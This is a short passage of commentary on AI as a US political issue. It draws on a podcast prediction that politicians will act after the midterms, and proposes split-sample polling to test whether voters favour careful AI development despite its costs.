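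In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, recorded in mid-2026, Leicht said that AI was filling more and more of the news and that "things are getting real". He expected politicians to wait for polling after the November midterm elections to see how much voters had cared about AI, and then feel that they had to do something in 2027.

If AI becomes one of American voters' main concerns and Congress still does nothing to restrain the most advanced systems, a lack of public urgency was probably not the main obstacle. It is easier to check Wiblin's claim that majorities already want careful development even if it reduces the American lead over China. Pollsters could present that cost, and others such as slower economic growth, to randomly chosen halves of a sample and see whether majorities still want careful development.
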